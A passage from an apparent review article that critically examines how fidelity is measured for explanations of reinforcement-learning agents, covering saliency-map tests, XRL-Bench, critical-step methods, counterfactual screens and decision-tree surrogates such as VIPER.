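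LIME's maps of the trained and randomised networks had very similar edges, although they differed on the other two measures. Huber and colleagues attributed the similarity to LIME dividing a given screen into the same patches each time, so the borders between patches stay fixed while the scores inside them change. This is probably harmless, but a researcher who had used only the edge measure would have rejected the method.

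The check can only rule methods out. A program that printed fresh random noise every time would pass it almost perfectly.

### Uncovering the screen

The insertion test is meant to grade the remaining methods. The researcher covers the whole screen, then uncovers the pixels, starting with those the saliency map ranks as most important. After each step, the researcher feeds the partly covered screen to the network and records its output for the action it chose on the full screen. If the map is right, the output should recover quickly, so the area under the output curve should be large. In the deletion test, the researcher starts with the full screen, covers the most important pixels first and checks whether the output drops quickly. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it is too similar to how these five methods produce their maps.

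They uncovered the 84 by 84 pixel screen 84 pixels at a time, or about 1.2% of it per step. They ran four versions, covering the screen with either black or random pixels and recording either the action-value or the advantage. They included the advantage because an action-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. The advantages they report for the agent's chosen action are positive, so their baseline must be lower than the one used for the lava grid, perhaps an average over the actions. They divided each action-value by its value on the full screen, so that every curve ended at 1. They had also tried forcing every curve to start at 0, but the agents sometimes valued a completely covered screen above the real one, which turned the curve upside down.

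The table gives the method with the largest average area in each test, with the area for a random map in brackets.

| Output and cover | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value, black | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | LIME 1.11 (0.56) |
| Action-value, random | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) |
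| Advantage, black | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) |
| Advantage, random | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) | Noise Sensitivity 0.38 (0.40) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

In two of the sixteen tests, the random map scored slightly better than every method. The margins were tiny compared with the spread between screens (a standard deviation of about 4 in Space Invaders), so it is fairer to call these results ties. Even a tie with random maps is a poor result, especially as Huber and colleagues had tuned each method to do well on this test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on a sample of ten screens.

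Much of the table depends on what the test uses to cover the screen. Occlusion Sensitivity had made its maps with black squares, and it did well when the test also used black. When Huber and colleagues switched it to grey squares, its Pac-Man score for the action-value rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the test with random pixels, but fell from 3.08 to 0.32, below that of a random map, in the test with black. SARFA's scores changed in much the same way when they switched it from black circles to blurring. So a high insertion score shows that the map predicts how the agent responds to one type of damage to the screen, and a different type gives a different ranking.

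The difference between the two outputs looks more meaningful. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected marked the in-game score as relevant, while all the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of a state's value but little reason to choose a particular action, such as going left. Huber and colleagues therefore recommend SARFA for explaining why the agent preferred an action, and Occlusion Sensitivity or RISE for explaining what its valuation of the state depends on. No method was best overall. RISE came closest to handling all four versions, but it did much worse than methods whose settings suited a particular version.

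Papers on newer methods still report scores of this kind. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents VisionMask, a network that learns to mark the relevant parts of the screen, and reports 14.9% higher insertion accuracy than existing methods on Super Mario Bros and three Atari games. It also reports a 30.08% higher F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, when the agent has to reproduce its original action from the marked parts alone. Both gains are much smaller than the change in a score that came from changing the colour of a square in the earlier benchmark.

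### Five measures in XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built a public benchmark at the games company NetEase. It covers agents that receive a table of numbers as well as agents that receive a screen. It has four measures of fidelity, each of which starts by ranking the input features by their importance according to the explanation:

- AIM: set the *K* most important features to zero and count how often the policy still picks the same action. Lower is better.
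- AUM: do the same with the *K* least important features. Higher is better.
- PGI: add a little random noise to the *K* most important features and measure the average change in the policy's output, E[|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|]. Higher is better.
- PGU: do the same with the *K* least important features. Lower is better.

Each final score is the area under the curve as *K* varies. The fifth measure, relative input stability (RIS), is the largest ratio of the proportional change in the explanation to the proportional change in the input, over small changes to the input. A lower score means a more stable explanation. RIS doesn't measure accuracy, since an explanation that never changed would get a perfect zero, and an accurate explanation may need to change sharply near a point where the policy switches actions.

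The tests on tabular data compared seven methods. Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's gradients, while Perturbation Saliency (the blurring approach of Noise Sensitivity), SARFA and TabularLIME alter the input. Xiong and colleagues developed the seventh, TabularSHAP, which records the agent's states and actions, trains a large set of decision trees to predict the action from the state, and computes Shapley values for the trees. These values therefore explain the trees, and they apply to the policy only to the extent that the trees rely on the same features as the network.

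These are the scores on Cart Pole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright:

| Method | AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ | RIS ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
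| Perturbation Saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP ranks first on both masking measures but second-last on PGI. TabularLIME ranks last on AIM but is almost level with the leaders on PGI. The pattern was similar across the four tabular tasks. TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of eight masking comparisons but only one of eight noise comparisons, while TabularLIME had the best score in four of the noise comparisons.

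Xiong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the noise measures, which they think lack a sound theoretical basis. But setting features to zero is no better founded. In Cart Pole, a zero for the pole's angle means that the pole is perfectly upright, so the mask replaces the angle with a false, favourable reading instead of hiding it. At least part of the disagreement more likely arises because the measures detect different changes. AIM and AUM detect only a change of action, and TabularSHAP explains trees that learned to predict actions, whereas PGI and PGU detect any change in the output, even when the action stays the same.

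Xiong and colleagues ranked the features once by signed importance and once by absolute importance, then kept the better result. SARFA and Perturbation Saliency give only positive numbers, so using absolute values could not improve their results.

Two results suggest that the masking measures sometimes fail altogether. In Flappy Bird, where the right move is to do nothing about ten times out of eleven, six of the seven methods scored worse on AUM than on AIM, meaning that hiding their "unimportant" features changed the action more often than hiding the "important" ones. In Pong, played from screen images, the policy kept its action in only 15 to 17% of cases when the test masked the least important pixels, about as often as two random choices among the game's six actions would match. Masking the most important pixels gave 11 to 15%, so the ranking had little effect.

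The most convincing evidence for TabularSHAP comes from outside the benchmark. In NetEase's fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint, the company's AI players kept attacking twice before a special move that expert players use after a single attack. TabularSHAP attributed the delay mainly to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers then found a programming error: after an attack, the game failed to register that the character was still on the ground. Once they fixed it, the AI players learned the expert sequence. This result supports the explanation, although it is a single case that the company chose to publish.

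### Disrupting the steps that supposedly mattered

Saliency maps concern single actions, while another group of methods identifies the steps that decided how a whole episode ended. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to finished episodes to relate their steps to the final reward. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network alongside the agent. At each step, this network can "blind" the agent, making it act at random, and it learns to do this without lowering the final reward. The steps at which it does not blind the agent are the critical ones. *RICE* (2024), from largely the same team, simplifies the second network's training by adding one term to its reward, which cuts training time by 16.8% on average.

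To test such an explanation, researchers disrupt the agent's actions at the steps it names and see how much return the agent loses. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the fidelity score as the difference in performance before and after disrupting a fixed number of steps. With *K* for that number, it is

fidelity(*K*) = *R*₀ − *R*_K

where *R*₀ is the average return of the undisturbed agent and *R*_K is its average return with the *K* most critical steps disrupted. *K* has to be the same for every method, since disrupting more steps usually costs more. The test also works in reverse: disrupting the steps that the explanation leaves out should make little difference.

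In the lava grid with *K* = 1, the four actions in the cell below the lava have values of 44, 43, 42 and −51. A random action there averages 19.5, so disrupting that step loses 44 − 19.5 = 24.5 points on average. An explanation that identifies that step as critical scores 24.5. On open floor, even the worst action loses only about 2 points, so an explanation that identifies a step there scores less than 2.

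But the agent that avoids lava and the one that memorised its route would both lose 24.5 points. The score depends on how many points a wrong action loses in that state, so it can support a claim that this was the moment that mattered, but not a claim about why the agent chose the right action. The score can also miss steps that matter jointly. If an agent has two chances to pick up a key, disrupting either one loses almost no points, but disrupting both loses the game.

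On this kind of test, StateMask beat the earlier methods that its inventors compared it with, and *RICE* reports scores comparable to StateMask's. Cheng, Yu and Xing note a weakness in methods such as EDGE, which learn from a fixed collection of episodes and so have little basis for judging states missing from it. But StateMask also has an unfair advantage if the test disrupts steps with random actions, because it learns which steps can tolerate random actions. Occlusion Sensitivity benefited from black squares in the same way. A test with a different disruption, such as repeating the previous action, would be a fairer comparison.

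Attacks on agents provide some further evidence. According to the same survey, an attacker who uses an explanation to choose 10% of the time steps and interferes with them can substantially reduce an agent's reward, and explanations with higher fidelity scores make these attacks more effective. This confirms that the scores reflect how well an explanation identifies the time steps where interference reduces reward, but the attacks are much the same experiment as the fidelity tests.

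### Scoring an explanation by what it does for training

These methods can also help to repair an agent. EDGE tried random actions at the critical steps of lost episodes, then gave the agent a lookup table of the actions that turned a loss into a win. StateMask restarted training from the critical states. An improvement in the agent's performance does not prove that the explanation was accurate.

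*RICE* provides good evidence against that reading. Restarting only from critical states, as StateMask's inventors proposed, did not always improve the agent. *RICE* mixes critical states with ordinary starting states and encourages more exploration, to keep the agent from overfitting. Its explanations score about the same on fidelity as StateMask's, so explanation accuracy gives little reason to prefer the new method. How much an agent gains depends heavily on what the engineers do with the explanation. Cheng, Yu and Xing accordingly list fidelity and the effect on later performance as separate criteria.

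Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, study language models tuned on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When the tuned model gives a bad response, Liu and colleagues explain it by finding the comparisons in the training data that led to it. The reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, and their algorithm looks for a small set of nearby comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the numbers for the bad response. In one example, the model recommended soft leggings for a job interview at a coffee shop, and the algorithm traced this to a comparison in which people had preferred advice about casual trousers.

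They then made the reward model unlearn these comparisons, which numbered between 836 and 1,073 in the cases they list, or a little over 2% of its training data. Next they trained the language model further on the prompts it had answered badly, with a penalty for drifting from its old behaviour on the prompts it had answered well. On the badly answered prompts, the new responses beat the old model's 68.6 to 81.3% of the time, depending on the model, task and judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that this "validates the high fidelity of our explanation".

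The test supports the explanation's accuracy only weakly, if at all. The language model received extra training on the same prompts that the test used, so it might have improved whichever comparisons the reward model had unlearned. The paper doesn't report a control in which the reward model unlearns the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. In a follow-up experiment, removing the penalty for drifting raised the win rate on the bad prompts to between 82.8 and 92.4%. The win rate was supposed to measure the explanation's accuracy, but that accuracy can't have gone up, because the method of explanation was the same. Over all the prompts, the new model won only 32.0 to 50.8% of the time, which is mostly worse than the model it was meant to improve.

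A test of accuracy would have to isolate the claim that these comparisons caused the bad response. One could retrain the reward model without them and see whether its score for that response falls further than when one removes the same number of random comparisons, or of other comparisons on the same subject. Liu and colleagues avoid retraining because of the expense. Their results show that the method as a whole improves the model, including on new test prompts, which will be enough for many engineers. But this substitutes a gain on a task for evidence of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

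### Feeding a counterfactual state back to the agent

Testers can check counterfactual states directly, by feeding each one to the agent. The share that produces the intended action is the validity of the method:

validity = *N*_T / *N*

where *N* is the number of altered states and *N*_T the number that work.

Many methods often fail this test. Olson and colleagues built the first such method for agents that play from a screen. It compresses the screen into a code meant to contain no trace of the agent's action, then generates a new screen from that code and the desired action. The training doesn't directly ensure that the agent will take the desired action on the new screen. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as translation between types of image, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. It sorts screens by the action the agent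 takes on them and trains a generator to turn, say, a "left" screen into a "right" screen with as few changes as possible.

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, rewarded as in the normal game | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for eating power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own cannon | 53% | 17% |

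The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so an agent acting at random would choose the intended action 17 to 20% of the time. Olson and colleagues' method does little better than that in four of the five cases. Their screens had nevertheless helped people to identify the agent that could not see its cannon, because the cannon stayed the same while other objects changed. The new method is a clear improvement, but for two of the agents a reader who trusted it would still be wrong more often than right. This could easily be fixed by checking each altered screen before showing it to anyone and discarding those that don't lead the agent to choose the intended action.

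Validity alone is too easy to achieve, because a completely different screen would count as a success if the agent went right on it. Testers therefore also measure how much of the screen has changed. GANterfactual-RL left 96 to 97% of pixel values unchanged in Space Invaders, but only 45 to 73% in Pac-Man. When half the values have changed, even slightly, it is hard to tell which change redirected the agent.

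The test has its own flaw here. These agents receive the last four frames together so that they can see movement, but the generator produces only one. Huber, Demmler and colleagues copy that frame four times before feeding it to the agent, so everything in the game appears to stand still. An agent might change its action because the ghosts have stopped moving, not because of the alteration. Giving the agent four copies of the original frame would show how often that happens.

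### Whether the scores agree with one another

Each of these scores except validity is an indirect estimate of accuracy, and the estimates can be checked against each other. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, did this with methods from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different examiners and questionnaires give consistent results. They used 10,000 small pictures and an image classifier that was right about 86% of the time. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector. The edge detector outlines shapes without using the classifier, so any sensible measure of fidelity should rank it last.

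Two of their three scores are averages over a deletion curve:

AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × Σ [ *f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*_k) ]

where *f* is the classifier's confidence, *x*₀ the original picture, *x*_k the picture after the loss of *k* pixels, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *L*. If the most relevant pixels go first, a large average is good. If the least relevant go first, a small one is good. The third score changes one pixel at a time and takes the correlation between each pixel's relevance on the map and the resulting drop in confidence.

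When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the least relevant pixels first, the edge detector was one of the two best methods. The ranking was roughly the reverse of the one they got by replacing the most relevant pixels first, where the edge detector did badly. Edge detectors give low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs. When the most relevant pixels went first, the best method also depended on the replacement colour, with a simple gradient method winning for the average colour and SHAP for random colours.

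The scores also varied widely from picture to picture, which the averages hide. To find out whether a score at least ranks the methods consistently, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between the rankings on different pictures and *D*ₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. It is 1 when every picture gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are random. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector, whose place in the rankings was fairly stable, it was 0.37. Some were as low as 0.04. A method that wins on average may therefore have produced the worse map for the particular decision someone is asking about.

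The scores also do not measure the same thing. A good explanation should have one high deletion average and one low one, but for SHAP the two averages had a correlation of 0.77 across pictures. Pictures on which SHAP looked good by one score therefore tended to be those on which it looked bad by the other. Perhaps both averages mostly reflect how easily the classifier loses confidence in a given picture, whichever pixels are deleted first.

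Tomsett and colleagues caution that one classifier cannot show how these scores behave in general, but the evidence from policies is similar. The best method on Huber and colleagues' Atari agents changed with the colour used to mask the input, and TabularSHAP dropped from first to sixth on Cart Pole when the test used noise instead of zeros. A fidelity score for a policy is hard to interpret without knowing the type of disruption, the output measured, the spread across states, and how a random map and an edge detector scored on the same test.

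One proposed fix, remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training picture and trains a new classifier on what is left. Damaged pictures then resemble the classifier's training data, so the damage itself should no longer disrupt its predictions. But the procedure takes a lot of computation, can evaluate only a method as a whole rather than a single map, and tests a different network from the one that needed explaining.

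A direct test of the scores would need cases in which the correct explanation is already known. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create such cases by generating pictures from simple rules. They could do this only for very simple networks, and the results predicted poorly what happened with the larger network.

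## Simpler copies of a policy and how closely they match it

A surrogate policy is easier to check than a saliency map because it predicts exactly which action the original takes in each state. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the state with an action at the end of each branch. Anyone who has both policies can run them on the same states and count how often they choose the same action. It is harder to decide which states to use and what agreement shows.

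### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which later researchers often use as a baseline. It extends DAgger, the algorithm that runs the copy and records what the expert would have done:

1. Let the network play some episodes and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network takes there.
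3. Weight each state by how much a mistake there could cost, and draw a training sample in which heavier states appear more often.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
5. Let the tree play, label the states it reaches with the network's actions, and add them to the collection.
6. Repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best tree.

The weight of a state *s* is

weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

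where the minimum runs over all the actions *a*. On the lava grid, this is the gap that summaries of important moments use: 95 in the cell below the lava and about 2 on open floor. The lava cell therefore appears in the sample nearly fifty times as often as a floor cell that the agent visits equally often.

These weights come from the network's own estimates, so they are wrong wherever the estimates are. When a network outputs only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability as the action-value. The weight then reflects how low a probability the network gives an action, which may have little to do with how many points that action would lose.

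Step 5 is included because a copy's small errors lead it into states that the network's own runs don't include. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* by copying expert networks into about 40,000 smaller policies. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, the copies earned more reward when training included states from their own runs than when it used only states from the expert's runs.

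In 2018, VIPER's trees matched their networks on several small tasks. In the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input instead of the screen, a tree of 769 nodes and the network both earned the maximum score of 21. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On Cart Pole, three nodes were enough. On a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it was too large for anyone to read. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees because a program can prove things about them, even when a person can't read them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

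### One wrong turn in a thousand

The usual fidelity score is the share of sampled states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write it as

fidelity = (1/|*S*|) × Σ 1{π_copy(*s*) = π_original(*s*)}

where *S* is the set of sampled states and each term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

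Suppose a network steers a robot through a long building in 1,000 steps, going straight at every step except step 501, when it turns left at a junction to reach the exit. A decision tree with no splits, which always goes straight, matches the network in 999 of those 1,000 states, so its fidelity is 99.9%. But it fails every episode because it misses the turn and ends up in a dead-end corridor, where the network would turn back at every step.

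Suppose also that a mistake at the junction costs 100 points and a mistake anywhere else costs 1. Other ways of comparing the two policies then give very different results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching actions, in states from the network's runs | 99.9% |
| The same, with each state weighted by the cost of a mistake | 90.9% |
| Matching actions, in states from the copy's own runs | 50% |
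| Runs that match from start to finish | 0% |
| Points per run | 0, against the network's 100 |

Weighting states by importance helps less than one might expect, because the 999 low-importance states together outweigh the junction. Sampling states from the copy's own runs shows the problem much more clearly. Comparing whole runs is the strictest test, but it also penalises harmless differences. If the environment is random, both policies have to be run with the same random events.

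Comparing returns catches this failure, but it can also rate highly a copy that behaves nothing like the original. Bastani and colleagues prove a theorem about a line of states that illustrates both errors. The best policy goes left, turns off the line just before its end, and earns *T* points, where *T* is the length of the task. One copy always goes left, so it differs from the best policy in only one state, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Another copy always goes right, which disagrees with the best policy in almost every state, but it earns slightly less than *T* from a different reward.

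Bastani and colleagues use this example to argue that an extraction method should consider how much mistakes reduce the return as well as how often they happen. I agree when the goal is a policy that performs well. But the second copy is almost entirely wrong about what the original does, despite its excellent return. A surrogate needs to do well on both agreement and return before it is a credible description of behaviour.

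### Scores from recent work

Qian and Zhao extended SILVER, an earlier method by Li, Siddique and Cao that handled only two actions. Their version computes Shapley values for each state and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it picks the state closest to the boundary between them and runs the network on that state to get an action. The surrogate learns only from these boundary states. The game Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 pairs of clusters, so its surrogates had only 36 training examples.

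One of these surrogates agreed with its Ms. Pac-Man agent 82.9% of the time but played badly. A tree for RoadRunner agreed with its agent only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than the agent. The comparison is only suggestive because the agents and games differ.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It dropped the boundary states and trained the copies on every state the network visited in its recorded episodes. It compared decision trees with linear regression, which predicts the action's number from a weighted sum of the features, and logistic regression, which computes a separate sum for each action and picks the action with the highest. The table gives the share of the original agent's return that each copy kept. DQN, PPO and A2C are the algorithms that trained the originals.

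| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

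In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the tree agreed with the DQN agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%. But the tree got less than half of the DQN agent's return, while logistic regression got nearly twice as much. Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. This makes sense for choosing a policy to run, but not for choosing an explanation, because a copy that gets nearly twice the original's return is clearly doing something different.

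The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state. A tree with a single leaf matches such an agent perfectly but explains nothing. Any agreement score should therefore appear next to the score for always guessing the most common action. In the long-building example, that score would also be 99.9%.

Qian and colleagues also scored different trees from the ones they printed. They measured agreement and return on the full trees, but cut the printed ones to a depth of three so that people could read them. The reported scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the printed trees are. For the Atari games, the branches depend on 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and nobody knows what "feature 13 is at most 0.81" means in the game. The LunarLander trees are much easier to interpret because their branches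 depend on speeds and angles.

Agreement and success can come apart even further. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER favours reward over consistency with the original. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the copy's action probabilities differ from the network's. They tested it in the strategy game StarCraft II, and these are the results for a battle between two teams of eight marines:

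| Copy | Agreement with the network | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger, tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| New method, support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| New method, nearest neighbours | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| New method, tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |

The five agreement scores are within three percentage points of each other, but the win rates range from almost none to nearly four in five. The copy with the highest agreement wins less than a quarter of its games. The two successful copies are also harder to read than a small tree, because a support vector machine separates the actions with boundaries in a space of many dimensions, and a nearest-neighbour model looks up the most similar recorded states. In an easier battle with three marines on each side, the new method's tree did score higher than VIPER's on both measures, with 89.3% agreement against 66.0% and a win rate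 of 87.7% against 77.8%.

Some surrogates only summarize a policy and wouldn't be used to act in its place. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy with a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action that leads from one group to another. In a test of about 2,000 steps in a navigation task, the graph predicted the agent's action 63.4% of the time in normal conditions and 42.8% of the time when an attacker replaced some of the agent's actions in risky states. Shefin and colleagues made new graphs for the attacked agent, so the drop doesn't come from using an outdated graph. Some decline is expected, though, because the graph has to describe a mixture of the agent's choices and the attacker's.

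For three agents with extra protection against attacks, the graph predicted only 31.7 to 34.3% of actions, so the explanation was least accurate for the agents that someone might want to deploy. One of these agents has a task policy and a safety policy, and the graph correctly identified which was in control 94.7% of the time. Shefin and colleagues attribute this to the task policy taking most of the actions, so guessing "task" every time would also have scored well. They say in their introduction that errors in estimating risk are below 33.5%, but only one of the five agents in their main results meets that figure. The errors for the other four range from 43.1 to 62.8%.

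*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses helper models instead of a copy of the policy. Each helper trains alongside the agent and learns how strongly one source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object, affects each state. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the system compares the helpers' outputs along both routes and produces a sentence such as "going up feels safer."

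Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these helpers by adding up the outputs for positive rewards, subtracting those for negative ones and choosing the action with the highest total. On a small grid, this matched the agent's action 72% of the time. A classifier trained to predict the action from the same outputs reached 76%, though part of that accuracy comes from the classifier rather than the helpers. In "critical" states, where at least one helper's output passed a threshold, the totals matched the agent's action 83% of the time, and more than 90% at higher thresholds. But the helpers determine which states are critical, so a state that matters to the agent would be left out if no helper's output passed the threshold.

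The mismatches in the grid experiment may be partly due to the agent discounting future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step and the helpers by 0.5. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight for the agent but only 0.1% for the helpers, so distant rewards influence the agent much more than the helpers.

In Crafter, a more complex game, Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared the helpers' combined values with the agent's and found an average error of 3.13% over nine runs. This is a weak test because a small error in value can reverse a choice between actions. In one of their grid examples, the average values along the two routes were 9.84 and 9.66, a difference of less than 2%.

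### Whether a copy explains anything but itself

Even if a surrogate passes every test of behaviour, many researchers would say that it explains only itself, not the original policy, since two policies can do the same thing for different reasons. Liu, Chen and Tan concede that matching outputs do not establish that two systems are equivalent. The route-memorising agent on the lava grid illustrates the same point, but it is only a thought experiment.

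*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) gives real cases of policies that behave identically. The researchers trained several networks on the same examples of expert play, starting each from different random weights. For each network, a program started at the first state, looked up the network's action, followed every possible outcome, and repeated this from each new state until it found no more. This produced a complete map of the states the policy can reach and how likely each step is. If two policies have the same map, nobody can tell them apart by watching them act in that environment.

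Gross and colleagues found networks with identical maps but different rankings of which input features mattered. They computed the rankings from gradients, which are a doubtful guide to what a network uses, so the rankings alone don't prove that the networks differed internally. But when the environment changed, combining such networks could work better than using any one of them. Combining them would make no difference if they all still acted alike, so at least some of the internal differences were real.

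A tree that perfectly copied one of these networks would copy all the others equally well, so it would provide the same explanation for each, although they respond differently to a change in the environment. The explanation also depends on the features that the researcher supplies. On the lava grid, a tree with the feature "lava is above the agent" could attribute a move to the right to lava, even when it copies the memorising agent. If the features are instead the agent's position and the contents of each cell, the lava cells never vary within a single layout, so the tree can't split on them. It then attributes every move to position, even when the network does react to lava. TabularSHAP's trees have the same weakness.

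A surrogate can also have faults that the original lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified game of Pong. Both played perfectly in tests, but a program that searched for possible failures found one in the tree. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network did not fail in that case, so anyone who used the tree to diagnose the network would have reported a fault that the network didn't have.

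Despite this objection, a surrogate tree that agrees with the policy on both the policy's runs and the tree's own runs is still good for predicting what the policy will do in similar conditions. That is enough for many users, but the agreement score doesn't support the claim that the policy acts for the reasons written in the tree.

### Running the copy in place of the network

One reply to the objection is to deploy the tree and discard the network. The tree's rules then produce the actions, so they can't misrepresent the policy being used. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) took this approach with a simulated racing car, training a network and then searching for a short, readable program that behaved similarly. The programs drove more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to environments outside their training.

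The simplified Pong game also shows the advantages of using a tree. After the program found the failure, Bastani and colleagues added one rule at the top of the tree to make it act more safely in that situation. They ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. A network would be far harder to repair and check in this way.

How much performance a simpler copy loses depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues found that small copies almost always matched their experts on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games, even with the best extraction method. These averages cover many kinds and sizes of copy, so a particular tree may do much better. No kind of policy was best on every task. Small neural networks tended to do better on simple control, and trees on Atari games. The trees in *ReShap* kept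 nearly all of the return in two Atari games but lost between 18 and 54% in LunarLander.

Other results are more favourable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports programs that people can read and edit, and that match the networks they came from. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) trains trees with at most 31 decision nodes to control a heat pump, using two months of data, and tests them on another 14 days. With enough nodes, the trees performed similarly to the network.

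A copy may do poorly because the network has learned a strategy that no small tree can express well, even if a different strategy would suit a tree and earn almost as much reward. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) gives this as a reason to train tree policies directly instead of extracting them from a trained network.

Deploying the tree also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it. The tree that plays Pong perfectly has 769 nodes, although it uses only one path through them to choose each action. Kohler and colleagues therefore estimate how hard one decision is to follow from the time the policy takes to choose an action, and how hard the whole policy is to read from its total size. The Atari trees in *ReShap* still need a neural network to turn the screen into features, so deploying them would solve only part of the original problem.

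A more serious risk is that the tree loses abilities that the network had. On the lava grid, a tree that can split only on position has to memorise its route, even if the network it copies avoids lava in any layout. Replacing the network with the tree would then make the agent less safe, even though agreement and return on the training grid would both stay perfect. Anyone planning such a replacement needs to test both policies on new layouts first. If a network has already caused an accident, deploying a tree afterwards does not explain what the network did.

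## Experiments that change the game or the network

A surrogate can copy all of a policy's moves and still give the wrong reasons for them. To test a reason, researchers have to predict how the policy would respond to a change if the reason were correct, then make the change and check. For example, if an agent goes right because of the lava above it, it should still avoid the lava when researchers move the lava elsewhere. Leike and colleagues changed the game by moving the bridge, and their agents failed that test. Other researchers have changed numbers inside the network instead.

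### Claims that an experiment can refute

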